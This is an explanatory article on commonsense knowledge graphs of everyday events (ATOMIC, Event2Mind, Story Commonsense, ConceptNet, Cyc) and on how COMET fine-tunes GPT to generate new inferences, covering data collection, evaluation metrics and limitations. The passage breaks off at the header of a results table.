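# Commonsense knowledge graphs of emotional reactions and social inference, from ATOMIC to COMET and their successors

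## What a commonsense knowledge graph of everyday events is

A commonsense knowledge graph is a large collection of short statements about ordinary life that a computer program can look up, follow from one to the next, or learn from. Since 2018, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have built several such graphs about what people do. For an everyday event, these graphs give the likely reason someone acted, how that person and others probably feel afterwards, and what tends to happen next.

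In the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", PersonX and PersonY stand for any two people. Most readers will assume that X wanted to be nice and feels good about it, and that Y feels flattered, smiles, and may well return the compliment. None of that is in the sentence. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) used this event to illustrate its graph, which holds 877,000 such inferences.

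*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) classifies this kind of knowledge as intuitive psychology, people's basic grasp of emotion, behaviour and motive. If someone drops a glass of water, we use intuitive physics to infer that the glass may shatter and the floor may get slippery, and intuitive psychology to infer that it was probably an accident and that the person is upset or embarrassed. Children make some inferences of both kinds at eighteen months. A program needs a source for them, and the obvious one is text.

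### Why text leaves out the obvious

Counting how often people write about an event is an easy but unreliable way to estimate how common it is. Gordon and Van Durme's 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* calls the gap between the world and what people write about it "reporting bias". In its counts from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. People wrote "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". They wrote about winning a race six times as often as about losing one, though most races have more losers than winners.

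Their explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, nobody writes that they paid for a book and then owned it. People also try to be interesting, so they are more likely to write about a murder than a hug. Some knowledge is hardly ever stated because people are born with it or learn it before they can talk. One of the examples is that people do and say things for reasons, such as to get pleasure or to avoid suffering. This is the most awkward item on the list for anyone who wants a graph of motives and feelings, because it covers a good part of what such a graph has to contain.

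Language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, could in principle avoid this problem because they generalise from text rather than merely count. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) reran the 2013 comparisons on models of the day and found that they avoided it only in part. The models gave reasonable estimates for some things people seldom mention, but they overestimated the frequency of rare and dramatic events, such as dying, even beyond the degree to which these are overrepresented in text. Given a story in which a man turns on a faucet, the largest version of the model GPT-2 produced one continuation in which water gushed out of the sink and another in which the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

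Later models are much larger, and size helps with some of this. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome the kinds of bias that come from which words appear near each other. Size helps less when nearly everyone leaves out the same thing. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that handle both images and text. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one web-scale collection express spatial relations between objects, and found that neither more data nor bigger models produced the missing spatial skill. Captions from annotators who were explicitly told to mention such relations did help.

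Their evidence concerns positions and counts, so it applies to feelings only by analogy. The remedy, though, is the one Sap and colleagues had already chosen for ATOMIC. They give reporting bias as their reason for crowdsourcing, which means paying many online workers to do small tasks, in this case writing down what people normally leave unsaid.

### Triples, and how they make a graph

The basic entry in a knowledge graph is a triple: a head, a relation and a tail. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). The head is "dog", the relation is HasA, and the tail, meaning the third element of the triple, is the word "tail".

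Each distinct phrase is a node, and each triple is a labelled arrow from one node to another, so triples that share a phrase are connected. ConceptNet contains (car, UsedFor, driving), (driving, FormOf, drive) and (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license). A program can follow these three arrows from "car" to "have license", even though nobody entered a fact about cars and licences.

In a graph of everyday events the head is a whole event, and the relation names the type of inference:

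- (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, xIntent, to be nice) gives the reason PersonX acts.
- (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, xReact, good) gives how PersonX feels afterwards.
- (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, oReact, flattered) gives how others feel afterwards.

ATOMIC has six more relations, including what PersonX needs beforehand and what others want to do next. One head and one relation can have many tails. After a test, PersonX may feel relieved, stressed, or both, and the graph can hold both answers. A triple therefore means that the tail is likely, and it has no slot for the circumstances in which the tail would be wrong.

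These graphs are also sparsely connected. Only 47,356 of ATOMIC's 309,515 nodes appear more than once, so most of the inferred phrases connect to only one event.

### Cyc, ConceptNet and Story Commonsense

Douglas Lenat started the best-known earlier attempt, Cyc, in 1984. His team set out to write down by hand, in formal logic, what everybody knows. The samples in Lenat (1995) include "You have to be awake to eat" and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because their writers safely assume that readers know them. By 2002 Cyc had taken $60 million and 600 person-years of work, and by 2017 it held about 24.5 million assertions, along with an inference engine, a program that derives new conclusions from the stored ones. Cyc was still subject to reporting bias, even though people wrote it by hand.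 Gordon and Van Durme repeat Lenat's story that it once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it had from that period were famous.

Cyc's logic can express far more than triples can. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, write that inference runs much too slowly in a logic rich enough to capture anything in English, so most builders settle for something fast and less expressive, such as a knowledge graph. They say Cyc has found ways round this trade-off. They list nested attitudes among the things a trustworthy system should handle, as when one country hopes that a second believes that a third is planning something. A tail in a knowledge graph can hold any phrase, so a worker could write "suspects that PersonX wants a favour", but the graph stores that phrase as a single string, with no separate entry for the suspicion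 or the favour.

Few outsiders could build on Cyc. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) left it out of their comparison of knowledge graphs in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* because its owners had discontinued the research licence and charged over $1 million for a commercial one. Cyc's reputation has faded, but Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive resource of this kind persists.

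ConceptNet uses ordinary words instead of formal logic. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that began in 1999 and collected everyday facts from volunteers over the web. Version 5.5 has more than 21 million edges between 8 million nodes, with 36 core relations. Most of the edges, 18.1 million, come from the dictionary Wiktionary, and the content reflects this. Hwang and colleagues counted 3.4 million English triples in the slightly later version 5.7 and found that 90% of them are taxonomic (a mango is a fruit) or lexical (one word is a synonym of another). A few relations, such as MotivatedByGoal and CausesDesire, concern people's mental states, but none of the 36 is reserved for how someone feels, and none distinguishes the person who acts from the person affected.

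Story Commonsense went straight at that gap. Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, took 15,000 five-sentence stories and had crowdworkers annotate, line by line, why each character acted and how each character felt. In one story the narrator has a cousin to stay, and the cousin turns out to be a slob. The work went in stages:

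1. Workers listed the characters and the lines that mention them.
2. Other workers voted on whether a character was acting deliberately in a line, and on whether the line would affect a character's feelings. The second vote covered characters whom the line does not mention, so the narrator could react to a sentence that was only about the cousin.
3. For the lines that passed, workers described the motive or the feeling in their own words. The narrator invites the cousin "to have company" and later feels "annoyed".
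4. For a third of the stories, workers also matched their words to categories from psychology: five broad needs from Abraham Maslow, nineteen finer motives from Steven Reiss and eight basic emotions from Robert Plutchik. "To have company" became *love* in Maslow's scheme and *family* in Reiss's. "Annoyed" became a mixture of sadness, disgust and anger.

The result was about 300,000 annotations. The categories were the expensive part, at roughly $4 a story compared with $1 for free text alone. Later graphs replaced the categories with short phrases and dropped the stories. A Story Commonsense annotation describes a particular character at a particular point in a plot, while an ATOMIC triple describes PersonX, who has no past. Dropping the stories made the knowledge reusable but removed most of the context a reader would use to tell one annoyed host from another.

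### Language models and how researchers score them

A graph on its own is silent about any event that nobody entered. To cover new events, researchers turned to language models. A language model takes the words so far and gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next token, which may be a piece of a word). The probability of a whole phrase w₁ … wₙ after a context c is the product of the steps:

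P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model's internal numbers, or parameters, are adjusted as it predicts missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text. This needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answers (Bhargava and Ng, 2022, *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for one task. COMET, for example, is a language model fine-tuned on triples so that it can write a tail for a head that was not in its training data. Few-shot prompting does not change the parameters. Instead, the user puts a few worked examples into the input, and the model continues the pattern.

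A decoding method turns the model's word probabilities into a phrase. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step, which can miss the most probable phrase. Suppose that after "PersonY feels" a model gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "flattered" 0.4. Greedy decoding takes "a". If the most probable next word is "bit", at 0.3, the probability of the phrase so far is 0.15. If the phrase instead ends after "flattered" with probability 0.9, its total probability is 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial phrases at each step, so it would find "flattered". It also produces a ranked list, which suits a task with many right answers.

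Scoring a model is hard because many answers can be right. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many words and short word sequences in the output also occur in reference answers that people wrote. It is easy to compute, but it gives low scores to correct answers that are worded differently from the references. For example, "pleased by the praise" shares no words with "flattered". Precision at 10 is the share of the model's ten most probable answers that human judges say make sense. The two scores can differ widely. One of the models that Sap and colleagues trained got a BLEU score of about 5 out of 100 for PersonX's feelings, while judges accepted 64% of its suggestions.

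Judges disagree among themselves, of course, and some of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and pₑ the share in which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) report an average kappa of 0.45 for the yes-or-no questions in Event2Mind, a collection of everyday events with people's likely intentions and feelings. This means that raters disagreed about half as often as they would have by answering at random. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. In Story Commonsense, pairs of workers agreed 91% of the time on whether one of Reiss's motives applied, mostly because any given motive usually doesn't. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.24.

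That much disagreement would be poor for a grammar exercise, but *Event2Mind* argues that questions about feelings have a range of correct answers, so some disagreement is part of the data. This is fair, but judges who accept a triple confirm only that it matches what they would expect, and no actual PersonY reports how the compliment felt.

### Typical reactions and theory of mind

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to infer what other people believe, want, intend and feel. Lenat and Marcus describe theory of mind during a conversation as a working model of what the other person knows, cares about and can do, which we build quickly and keep revising. According to Sap and colleagues, the kind of inferential knowledge in their graph, ATOMIC, enables people to develop theories of mind about others. *Event2Mind* has the more modest aim of modeling "stereotypical" intents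 and reactions.

The stereotype has some value because much of what people believe about one another is true only by default, and somebody who did not know that compliments usually please would be a poor judge of the exceptions. On this view, understanding people consists of knowing their typical reactions and knowing when to set that knowledge aside. The sceptical view is that a model can produce the typical answer without understanding the person at all, because the typical answer is what people usually say, or what crowdworkers usually write when asked. Lenat and Marcus make this complaint about language models in general, calling their outputs "*plausible*, but not necessarily *correct*".

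Under both views, a model would output "flattered" for the event alone. The views predict different outputs if PersonY has just overheard PersonX making fun of them. A human reader would immediately drop "flattered" and could explain why. A model that predicts typical reactions may understand people well enough to do the same, or it may only reproduce what people usually say. The systems and experiments from 2018 to 2026 give evidence for both views.

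## How Event2Mind and ATOMIC collected intentions, reactions and effects

Event2Mind and ATOMIC both date from 2018 and share several authors at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For both, researchers took short event phrases from existing text, replaced the people in them with placeholders, and paid crowdworkers to write down what the text leaves out. Event2Mind covers only intentions and feelings, while ATOMIC adds what people need beforehand, what they want next, what happens to them and what they are like.

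### Event2Mind's events and questions

Rashkin and colleagues extracted verb phrases from stories, books and blogs using a parser, a program that analyzes the grammar of sentences, and added the verb idioms in Wiktionary. The kappa values in the table measure how much workers later agreed on the yes-or-no questions about each event.

| Source | Events | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories (ROC Stories) | 13,627 | 0.57 |
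| Books (Google Syntactic N-grams) | 7,066 | 0.39 |
| Blogs (Spinn3r) | 2,130 | 0.41 |
| Wiktionary idioms | 1,916 | 0.42 |
| All unique events | 24,716 | 0.45 |

The researchers wanted events general enough to reuse but concrete enough to label, so they kept only phrases that occurred often and contained two to four content words (words other than ones like "the" and "to"). They kept an object if it often appeared with its verb, as in "PersonX eats pasta for dinner", and otherwise replaced it with a blank, as in "PersonX eats ___ for dinner". About 22% of the final events contain a blank.

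Replacing names and pronouns with placeholders creates an ambiguity. In "he ate his lunch", the lunch may belong to someone else, which would make the event a theft. Workers therefore selected the plausible combinations of people, keeping "PersonX punches PersonY's lights out" and rejecting "PersonX punches PersonX's lights out". This step removed 8,406 of 17,806 candidate events.

Three workers then annotated each event, for ten cents apiece. They could reject a phrase that made no sense or had too many meanings, but they rated 91% of the events as valid. For those they answered three questions, with up to three short answers to each:

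1. Does PersonX willingly cause this event, and if so, why?
2. How does PersonX typically feel after the event?
3. Does the event affect other people, and if so, how do they typically feel?

The instructions included the word "typically", so the workers were describing a usual person. The other people in the third question need not be mentioned in the phrase. For example, they include the students if PersonX yells at the classroom.

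For "PersonX drops a hint", one of the intentions is "to be subtle". PersonX feels "sly", "secretive" or "frustrated", and the others are "oblivious", "surprised" or "grateful". The answers for the others describe different outcomes, since an oblivious person has missed the hint that a grateful person has taken.

Workers judged that PersonX willingly caused 86% of the events (kappa 0.48) and that 26% involved other people (kappa 0.41). Most of Event2Mind is therefore about one person acting on purpose without involving anyone else. It still contains much that older resources lacked. A quarter of the events had some entry in ConceptNet, but fewer than 1% had one that overlapped with the feelings the workers wrote down.

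### The first model and its use on film scripts

The point of collecting the answers was to train a model that could produce them for new events. Rashkin and colleagues used an encoder-decoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses the words of the event into a list of numbers, h. A decoder turns h into an answer. In the simpler of two designs, the decoder chooses from 14,034 common words and short phrases:

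v = softmax(W h + b)

Here the network uses W and b, numbers it learns in training, to score every candidate phrase, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The other design generates the answer one word at a time. Both designs have one encoder and three decoders, for PersonX's intention, PersonX's reaction and other people's reactions. The decoders train together, so the model can use what the encoder learns from intentions to predict feelings.

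The researchers trained on 80% of the events and kept 10% for the final test. They measured recall at 10, the share of cases in which a worker's answer was among the model's ten most probable outputs. The model version that read the event in both directions and generated its answer word by word scored 40% for intentions, 40% for PersonX's reactions and 67% for others' reactions.

The 67% is misleading because the answer for most events was "none", which the researchers recorded when workers said an event affected nobody else. A model that always included "none" among its ten guesses would score well on others' reactions without predicting any feelings. The actual model did worse on others' reactions when the event explicitly mentioned other people.

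The choice of encoder made little difference to recall. One version averaged the word vectors, which discards word order, and it also recovered 40% of intentions. This may be because the phrases are short and PersonX is nearly always the one acting, so word order adds little information. Human judges, however, preferred the outputs of the more elaborate encoders. The version that processes the event in both directions did particularly poorly on idioms, whose meaning does not follow from their words.

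Rashkin and colleagues then applied the model to the scene descriptions of 772 film scripts, with more than 21,000 characters. In *Pretty Woman*, Vivian sits on her bed, lost in thought, and the model's inference is that she is sad or worried. The analysis ran as follows:

1. A program extracted events from the descriptions and replaced the characters with placeholders, so the model had no information about gender.
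2. For each event the model generated its ten most probable intentions and reactions.
3. A standard psychological word list, LIWC, sorted these into categories such as friendship, achievement and anger.
4. A regression tested which categories went with female or male characters. It controlled for how much text described each character, because women appear in only 29.4% of scenes.

The intentions inferred from female characters' actions more often involved friends, family, food and sex, while those inferred from male characters' actions more often involved power, achievement, anger and death. Others reacted more positively to the women, and with more sadness and anger to the men. Since characters appeared in the model's input only as PersonX, the difference must come from the actions that screenwriters give to men and women. The pattern was similar in the crowdworkers' own annotations.

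A model of typical reactions suits this analysis because the analysis is about types of behaviour across thousands of characters. It would be a poor way to understand any one of them. If a character bakes a cake to poison her sister, the scene description may include only the baking, and the model would infer a friendly intention and add it to the women's total.

### ATOMIC's nine relations

Sap and colleagues extended the three questions to nine relations and illustrated seven of them with the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) uses the same event and gives examples for the other two, xNeed and xEffect. The questions in the table are adapted from *Don't Lose Yourself! Empathetic Response Generation via Explicit Self-Other Awareness* (2022).

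| Relation | Question | Answer for the compliment |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why does PersonX do it? | to be nice |
| xNeed | What does PersonX need to do first? | to think of something nice to say |
| xAttr | How would people describe PersonX? | flattering, caring |
| xReact | How does PersonX feel afterwards? | good |
| xWant | What does PersonX want to do next? | to chat with PersonY |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX as a result? | feels good |
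| oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | flattered |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | to compliment PersonX back |
| oEffect | What happens to others as a result? | smile |

The entry for xEffect is a feeling and would fit better under xReact. A clearer example of an effect is that PersonX "gets thanked" in the event "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". But the boundary between effects and feelings is blurred in ATOMIC too, as Sap and colleagues give "starts to panic" as an effect of "PersonX calls the police".

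They group the nine relations in two ways. One goes by what the tail describes:

- **Mental states:** xIntent, xReact and oReact.
- **Events:** xNeed, xWant, xEffect, oWant and oEffect.
- **Persona:** xAttr, the only relation about what someone is like.

The other grouping is by causation. Intentions and needs are causes of the event, traits are "stative" (they hold throughout), and the remaining six relations are effects, which are split into those that concern PersonX and those that concern others. Another distinction separates what people do voluntarily, such as returning a compliment, from what happens to them involuntarily, such as smiling or feeling flattered.

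ATOMIC has six relations for PersonX but only three for the other people involved, with no oIntent, oNeed or oAttr. Sap and colleagues left out combinations they thought unlikely to produce useful common sense, because usually only the person acting causes the event. That is reasonable for predicting what comes next, but it leaves no relation for recording PersonY's character. A reader who knows that PersonY distrusts flattery, for example, would predict a different reaction to the compliment.

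### Collecting 877,108 triples

ATOMIC's 24,313 base events come from the same kinds of text as Event2Mind's and use the same blanks and placeholders. For events with several people, three workers checked which mentions referred to the same person, and the researchers kept a reading if at least two workers accepted it. This matters because "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" probably describes an accident, while "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" probably describes an assault.

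The researchers split the relations into four tasks: intentions and reactions, needs and wants, effects, and attributes. For each relation, up to three workers each wrote up to four likely answers, earning more than $12 an hour. Five of the relations do not apply to every event, so workers first said whether the question was relevant. For instance, PersonX looking at PersonX's own house may not cause anyone else to react.

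ATOMIC uses only free text, without the psychological categories of Story Commonsense. Sap and colleagues argue that workers need time to learn a large set of labels, which slows collection, and that any fixed set would be too small to cover what people know about events. The tutorial slides *Commonsense resources* add that different phrasings allow more nuance. A scheme of eight emotions might label both "impressed" and "happy that PersonX won" as joy.

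ATOMIC contains 877,108 distinct triples, or about 36 for each base event. About 59% have an event as the tail, 24% a mental state and 16% a trait. Traits repeat most often, because the 143,176 triples about what PersonX is like use only 11,495 different tails. Each of these tails appears about twelve times on average, compared with about twice for tails that describe events.

Earlier graphs contained very little of this. Sap and colleagues matched ATOMIC's relations to ConceptNet's as closely as they could and found that the two graphs shared at most 7% of triples for wants, 2% for reactions and none for attributes. OpenCyc, the public version of Cyc, contained 0.42% of ATOMIC's events.

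Balogh also compares a sample from ATOMIC with the primitives that Roger Schank proposed in 1972 as the building blocks of all human events, such as transferring a possession, moving somewhere and passing on information. These primitives could explain only 10% of the sample, and the most common changes in the real-world data were in what people want, feel and are. Balogh takes this as evidence about the structure of events, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of ATOMIC's nine relations come from questions directly about wants, feelings or attributes, and Balogh's conversion turns the answers into those kinds of change.

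The graph is also shallow. Workers wrote answers about the base events but were not asked what followed from those answers. The entry for the compliment, for example, includes PersonY complimenting PersonX back but usually nothing that follows from it. *Dense-ATOMIC* (2022) calls these missing links a major gap in the graph's coverage and trains a model to add them.

To check quality, Sap and colleagues showed the answers for 100 events to other crowdworkers, who selected the ones they thought valid. They accepted 86.2% on average, ranging from 78.4% for PersonX's traits to 95.2% for PersonX's feelings.

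### Predicting answers for held-out events

Sap and colleagues trained encoder-decoders on ATOMIC much as Rashkin and colleagues had on Event2Mind, but tested them more strictly. Event2Mind's split was random, so "PersonX eats pasta for dinner" could be in the training set and a near-copy in the test set. ATOMIC's split puts all events that begin with the same two content words in the same set.

The main experiment compared separate and shared encoders. The baseline had nine independent encoder-decoders, one for each relation. In the other models, groups of related relations shared an encoder so the network could learn from all of their examples. The researchers tried three ways of grouping the relations: voluntary versus involuntary, PersonX versus others, and before versus after the event.

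Each model produced ten answers per relation for 100 held-out events, and five crowdworkers picked out the valid ones. Precision at 10 averaged 45.3% with separate encoders. Sharing encoders raised it to 47.9% when relations were grouped as voluntary or involuntary, 46.8% when they were grouped as before or after the event, and 46.4% when they were grouped as PersonX or others. The table gives results for the baseline, the best shared model and the workers' own answers.

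| Relation | Separate encoders (%) | Voluntary/involuntary encoders (%) | Workers' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xReact | 63.6 | 71.2 | 95.2 |
| xIntent | 51.7 | 61.3 | 91.4 |
| xAttr | 52.2 | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| xWant | 51.6 | 52.4 | 90.9 |
| xNeed | 48.7 | 49.8 | 82.0 |
| xEffect | 47.5 | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| oReact | 32.9 | 36.0 | 86.1 |
| oWant | 35.5 | 34.7 | 83.1 |
| oEffect | 22.9 | 26.5 | 84.6 |
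| Average | 45.3 | 47.9 | 86.2 |

The benefit of sharing is statistically significant but uneven. Most of it comes from PersonX's intentions and feelings, which gained about ten and eight points respectively. Five of the nine relations changed by about a point or less, and two of those five declined.

The test-set figures do not support Sap and colleagues' claim that the shared models also scored best on BLEU, which measures word overlap. Separate encoders had the best BLEU score on five relations and shared encoders on two. A nearest-neighbour baseline, which reuses the answers from the most similar training event, scored best on the other two, oReact and oEffect. BLEU is crude, as they acknowledge, and the human judgements deserve more weight. Still, it is a little disappointing that no neural model beat this baseline on oReact, which covers how others feel.

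The share of valid answers differs much more between PersonX and everyone else than it does between models. The best shared model's answers about feelings were valid 71% of the time for PersonX and 36% for others. Missing context cannot fully explain the lower score for others, because the workers saw the same bare phrases and other people accepted 86% of what they wrote about others' feelings.

The test itself probably explains part of the gap, though it is unclear how much. Workers could say that an event affected nobody else, or give only one answer, while the models had to give ten. If ATOMIC's events resemble Event2Mind's, about a quarter of which involved other people, then many of the models' lists described other people's feelings about events that involved no one else.

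The sample outputs suggest that the models also had difficulty with some events. For "PersonX bakes bread", the model predicted that PersonX needed to go to the store and mix ingredients, and would get dirty, much as the workers wrote. For "PersonX leaves without PersonY", the workers expected PersonY to become nervous, look for PersonX or ask about them. The model's predictions for PersonY included "cry" and "miss PersonX", but also "have a good time" and "be killed".

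### A range of answers instead of one

Neither project tried to find the single correct reaction to an event. Both cite *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012), which studied how readers decide whether an event in a news report really took place. If a newspaper prints that a company said its profits were up, for example, readers differ in how sure they are that profits rose. De Marneffe and colleagues asked ten workers to judge each of 642 such sentences, using seven options from "certainly happened" to "certainly did not". All ten agreed on only 26% of the sentences, though at least six agreed on 78%. The judgements were still systematic, and *Did It Happen?* concludes that a model should predict how they are distributed.

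Rashkin and colleagues apply this to feelings. They regard variation among workers as "only as expected", because a language model trained on several workers' answers learns a probability for each answer.

I think the argument is right about feelings in general, but it doesn't account for annotator error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates disagreement caused by different beliefs about the correct answer from disagreement caused by annotators expressing their beliefs unreliably. A worker who thinks that most people feel relieved after a test adds information, while one who misreads the phrase adds an error. Event2Mind and ATOMIC have no way to distinguish the two beyond removing workers who seemed unreliable overall.

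Three workers are also too few to show what a distribution looks like. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examined GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels from an average of 3.4 annotators each, to estimate how much of a typical classifier's error is unavoidable because the annotators themselves disagree. The estimate ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. After further corrections for annotators' mistakes, the only claim that held up was that at least about 33% is unavoidable. These results support the view that some disagreement about emotions is real and would remain even with better models, but they also show how little three opinions reveal about any particular text.

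ATOMIC's published form loses some of the information that the workers provided. The 877,108 triples are distinct, so an answer that all three workers gave counts once, the same as an odd answer from one worker. The later validity check does not show how many workers gave an answer, because workers only marked it as valid or not. The models do benefit from repetition, since each worker's answers formed a separate training example.

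Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, show that a follow-up to an event can be valid without being typical. They had a language model write two plausible follow-ups for everyday events from the ATOMIC graphs, one meant to be typical and the other less so. For "Anahita thanks her boss", the typical follow-up is that she means it and the atypical one is that she is in tears. Workers then rated how likely each follow-up is in general. They rated the intended typical one higher in 80% of the pairs, but at least two out of three raters called it likely and the other one unlikely in only 36%. A graph that accepts any plausible follow-up therefore contains many that people would not call typical, which matters if its purpose is to record typical reactions.

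### Events without their context

The base events have no setting, no history and no named people. This helps with coverage, because 24,313 events could not represent everyday life if each one belonged to a particular story. The placeholders may also keep out some prejudice. *Commonsense resources* illustrates this with "PersonX clutches a gun", followed by the same event with the names Karen and Jaquain. A worker who sees only PersonX has no name from which to guess a motive. (Workers presumably still picture somebody, and who they picture may depend on where they live.)

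The drawback is that each worker has to imagine the missing situation. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning* includes an extreme case, the incomplete phrase "PersonX uses PersonX's ___ to obtain". PersonX might be using a ladder to obtain apples or an uncle to obtain a job. The workers nevertheless wrote that PersonX wants "to have an advantage" and feels "pleased", "smug" and "excited", while others feel "annoyed", "angry" and "worried". They apparently imagined something more like the uncle example, but the graph doesn't record what situation they had in mind.

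This complicates the defence of multiple answers, because workers who disagree may be expecting different feelings in the same situation or picturing different situations. Sap and colleagues deliberately invited some of the latter by asking for answers "covering multiple possible situations", so PersonX might have brewed the coffee or bought it. This is harmless for coffee, but less so for "PersonX puts PersonX's trust in PersonY", whose entry appears in *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (2019). PersonX's reactions include "safe, not alone" and "understood", while the effects on PersonX include "stays faithful" and "is betrayed".

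Each of these answers is sensible, but they do not all fit the same situation. A program that looks up the event gets all of them, with no indication that someone who is betrayed usually stops feeling safe. People who hear the sentence without context have the same range of possibilities in mind, but they narrow it as they learn more.

De Marneffe and colleagues give an example of this narrowing from their own material. A reader who learns that police denied drug dealers had been tipped off will change their mind when the next sentence says a reporter accidentally warned the dealers. The study's workers still judged each sentence alone, partly because the researchers were unsure how to model the effect of context. ATOMIC's workers never saw a next sentence either, so models trained on their answers had no examples of anyone changing a prediction. Later researchers had to collect or generate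 such examples separately.

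## How COMET trains a language model to write new inferences

Sap and colleagues gave their encoders ready-made word vectors, but trained the parts of the network that combined the words and wrote the answers only on ATOMIC's triples. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) took GPT, a language model that OpenAI had already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it on the same triples. The result is a knowledge model, a language model that takes a head and a relation and writes the tail. COMET is short for Commonsense Transformers, after the type of neural network that GPT uses.

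Because the input is ordinary text, the head does not have to come from ATOMIC or follow its format. The training events use placeholders instead of names, but the trained model also accepts sentences with names, such as "Tom asked Jessica if he could use her car".

### Turning a triple into a token sequence

GPT continues a single sequence of tokens, so each triple has to become one. For the triple (PersonX goes to the mall, xIntent, to buy clothes), the sequence contains:

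1. the tokens of the head, "PersonX goes to the mall";
2. mask tokens, which have no content and apparently serve as padding, since heads differ in length;
3. a single token for the relation, xIntent;
4. the tokens of the tail, "to buy clothes".

GPT's vocabulary had no token for xIntent or oReact, so Bosselut and colleagues added one for each relation. The model represents every token as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Existing words kept the embeddings from GPT's earlier training, while the new tokens started with random numbers. The token oReact therefore had no initial connection to feelings or to other people, and the model had to learn its meaning from the tails that came after it.

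To each embedding the model adds a second list of numbers for the token's position, because it would otherwise have no information about word order. The sequence then passes through 12 layers. In each layer, tokens take in information from the tokens before them through a calculation known as attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). In the formula, d is the length of a key. The network compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. Each layer does this 12 times in parallel with different parameters. When COMET chooses the word after "to buy", it can give a lot of weight to "mall" and to the relation token. The encoder-decoders of 2018 had to compress the whole event into one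 list of numbers before they wrote anything.

Bosselut and colleagues also trained a version on ConceptNet in which they wrote the relations as ordinary words, so that IsA became "is a". Overall scores were almost the same as with new relation tokens, though the ordinary words helped in some cases. For example, when prompted for what a dove symbolises, the model produced "purity" with ordinary words and "submarine" with new tokens.

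### The loss on the tail

In training, the model assigns a probability to each token of the correct tail, given everything before it. The loss is a penalty for low probabilities:

L = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the tail only

The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Tail token | Probability | −log (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| buy | 0.25 | 1.39 |
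| clothes | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Whole tail | 0.04 | 3.22 |

Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss. If the changes raised the probability of "buy" to 0.5 and "clothes" to 0.4, the whole tail would have a probability of 0.16 and the loss would fall to 1.83.

The head and the relation serve as context but do not count toward the loss. If they did, the model would also be trained to predict the event, which it never needs to do because the user supplies it.

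When a head and relation have several tails, each tail forms a separate training example. The model cannot give all of them a probability of 1, so it minimizes its average loss by dividing the probability among them.

Perplexity, a standard measure, is e raised to the average loss per token. In the example it is e^(3.22/3), or about 2.9, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. COMET's perplexity on the workers' answers for held-out events was 11.1.

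Bosselut and colleagues trained one model on all nine relations, using 710,000 triples in batches of 64 for at most 50,000 batches, or about four and a half passes through the data. Training nine separate models gave slightly worse perplexity (11.7) and almost the same BLEU score, so how the relations were grouped made little difference, as Sap and colleagues had also found.

### Human ratings with and without pretraining

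The main evaluation followed the one for ATOMIC. COMET generated ten tails per relation by beam search for each of 100 held-out events, and five crowdworkers judged each list. Each model's score is the share of its 45,000 judgements that were positive.

COMET averaged 56.5%, compared with 47.9% for the best of Sap and colleagues' models. To find out how much GPT's earlier training contributed, Bosselut and colleagues also trained the same network on ATOMIC from random parameters. This version averaged 49.5%.

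| Relation | Without pretraining (%) | With pretraining (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
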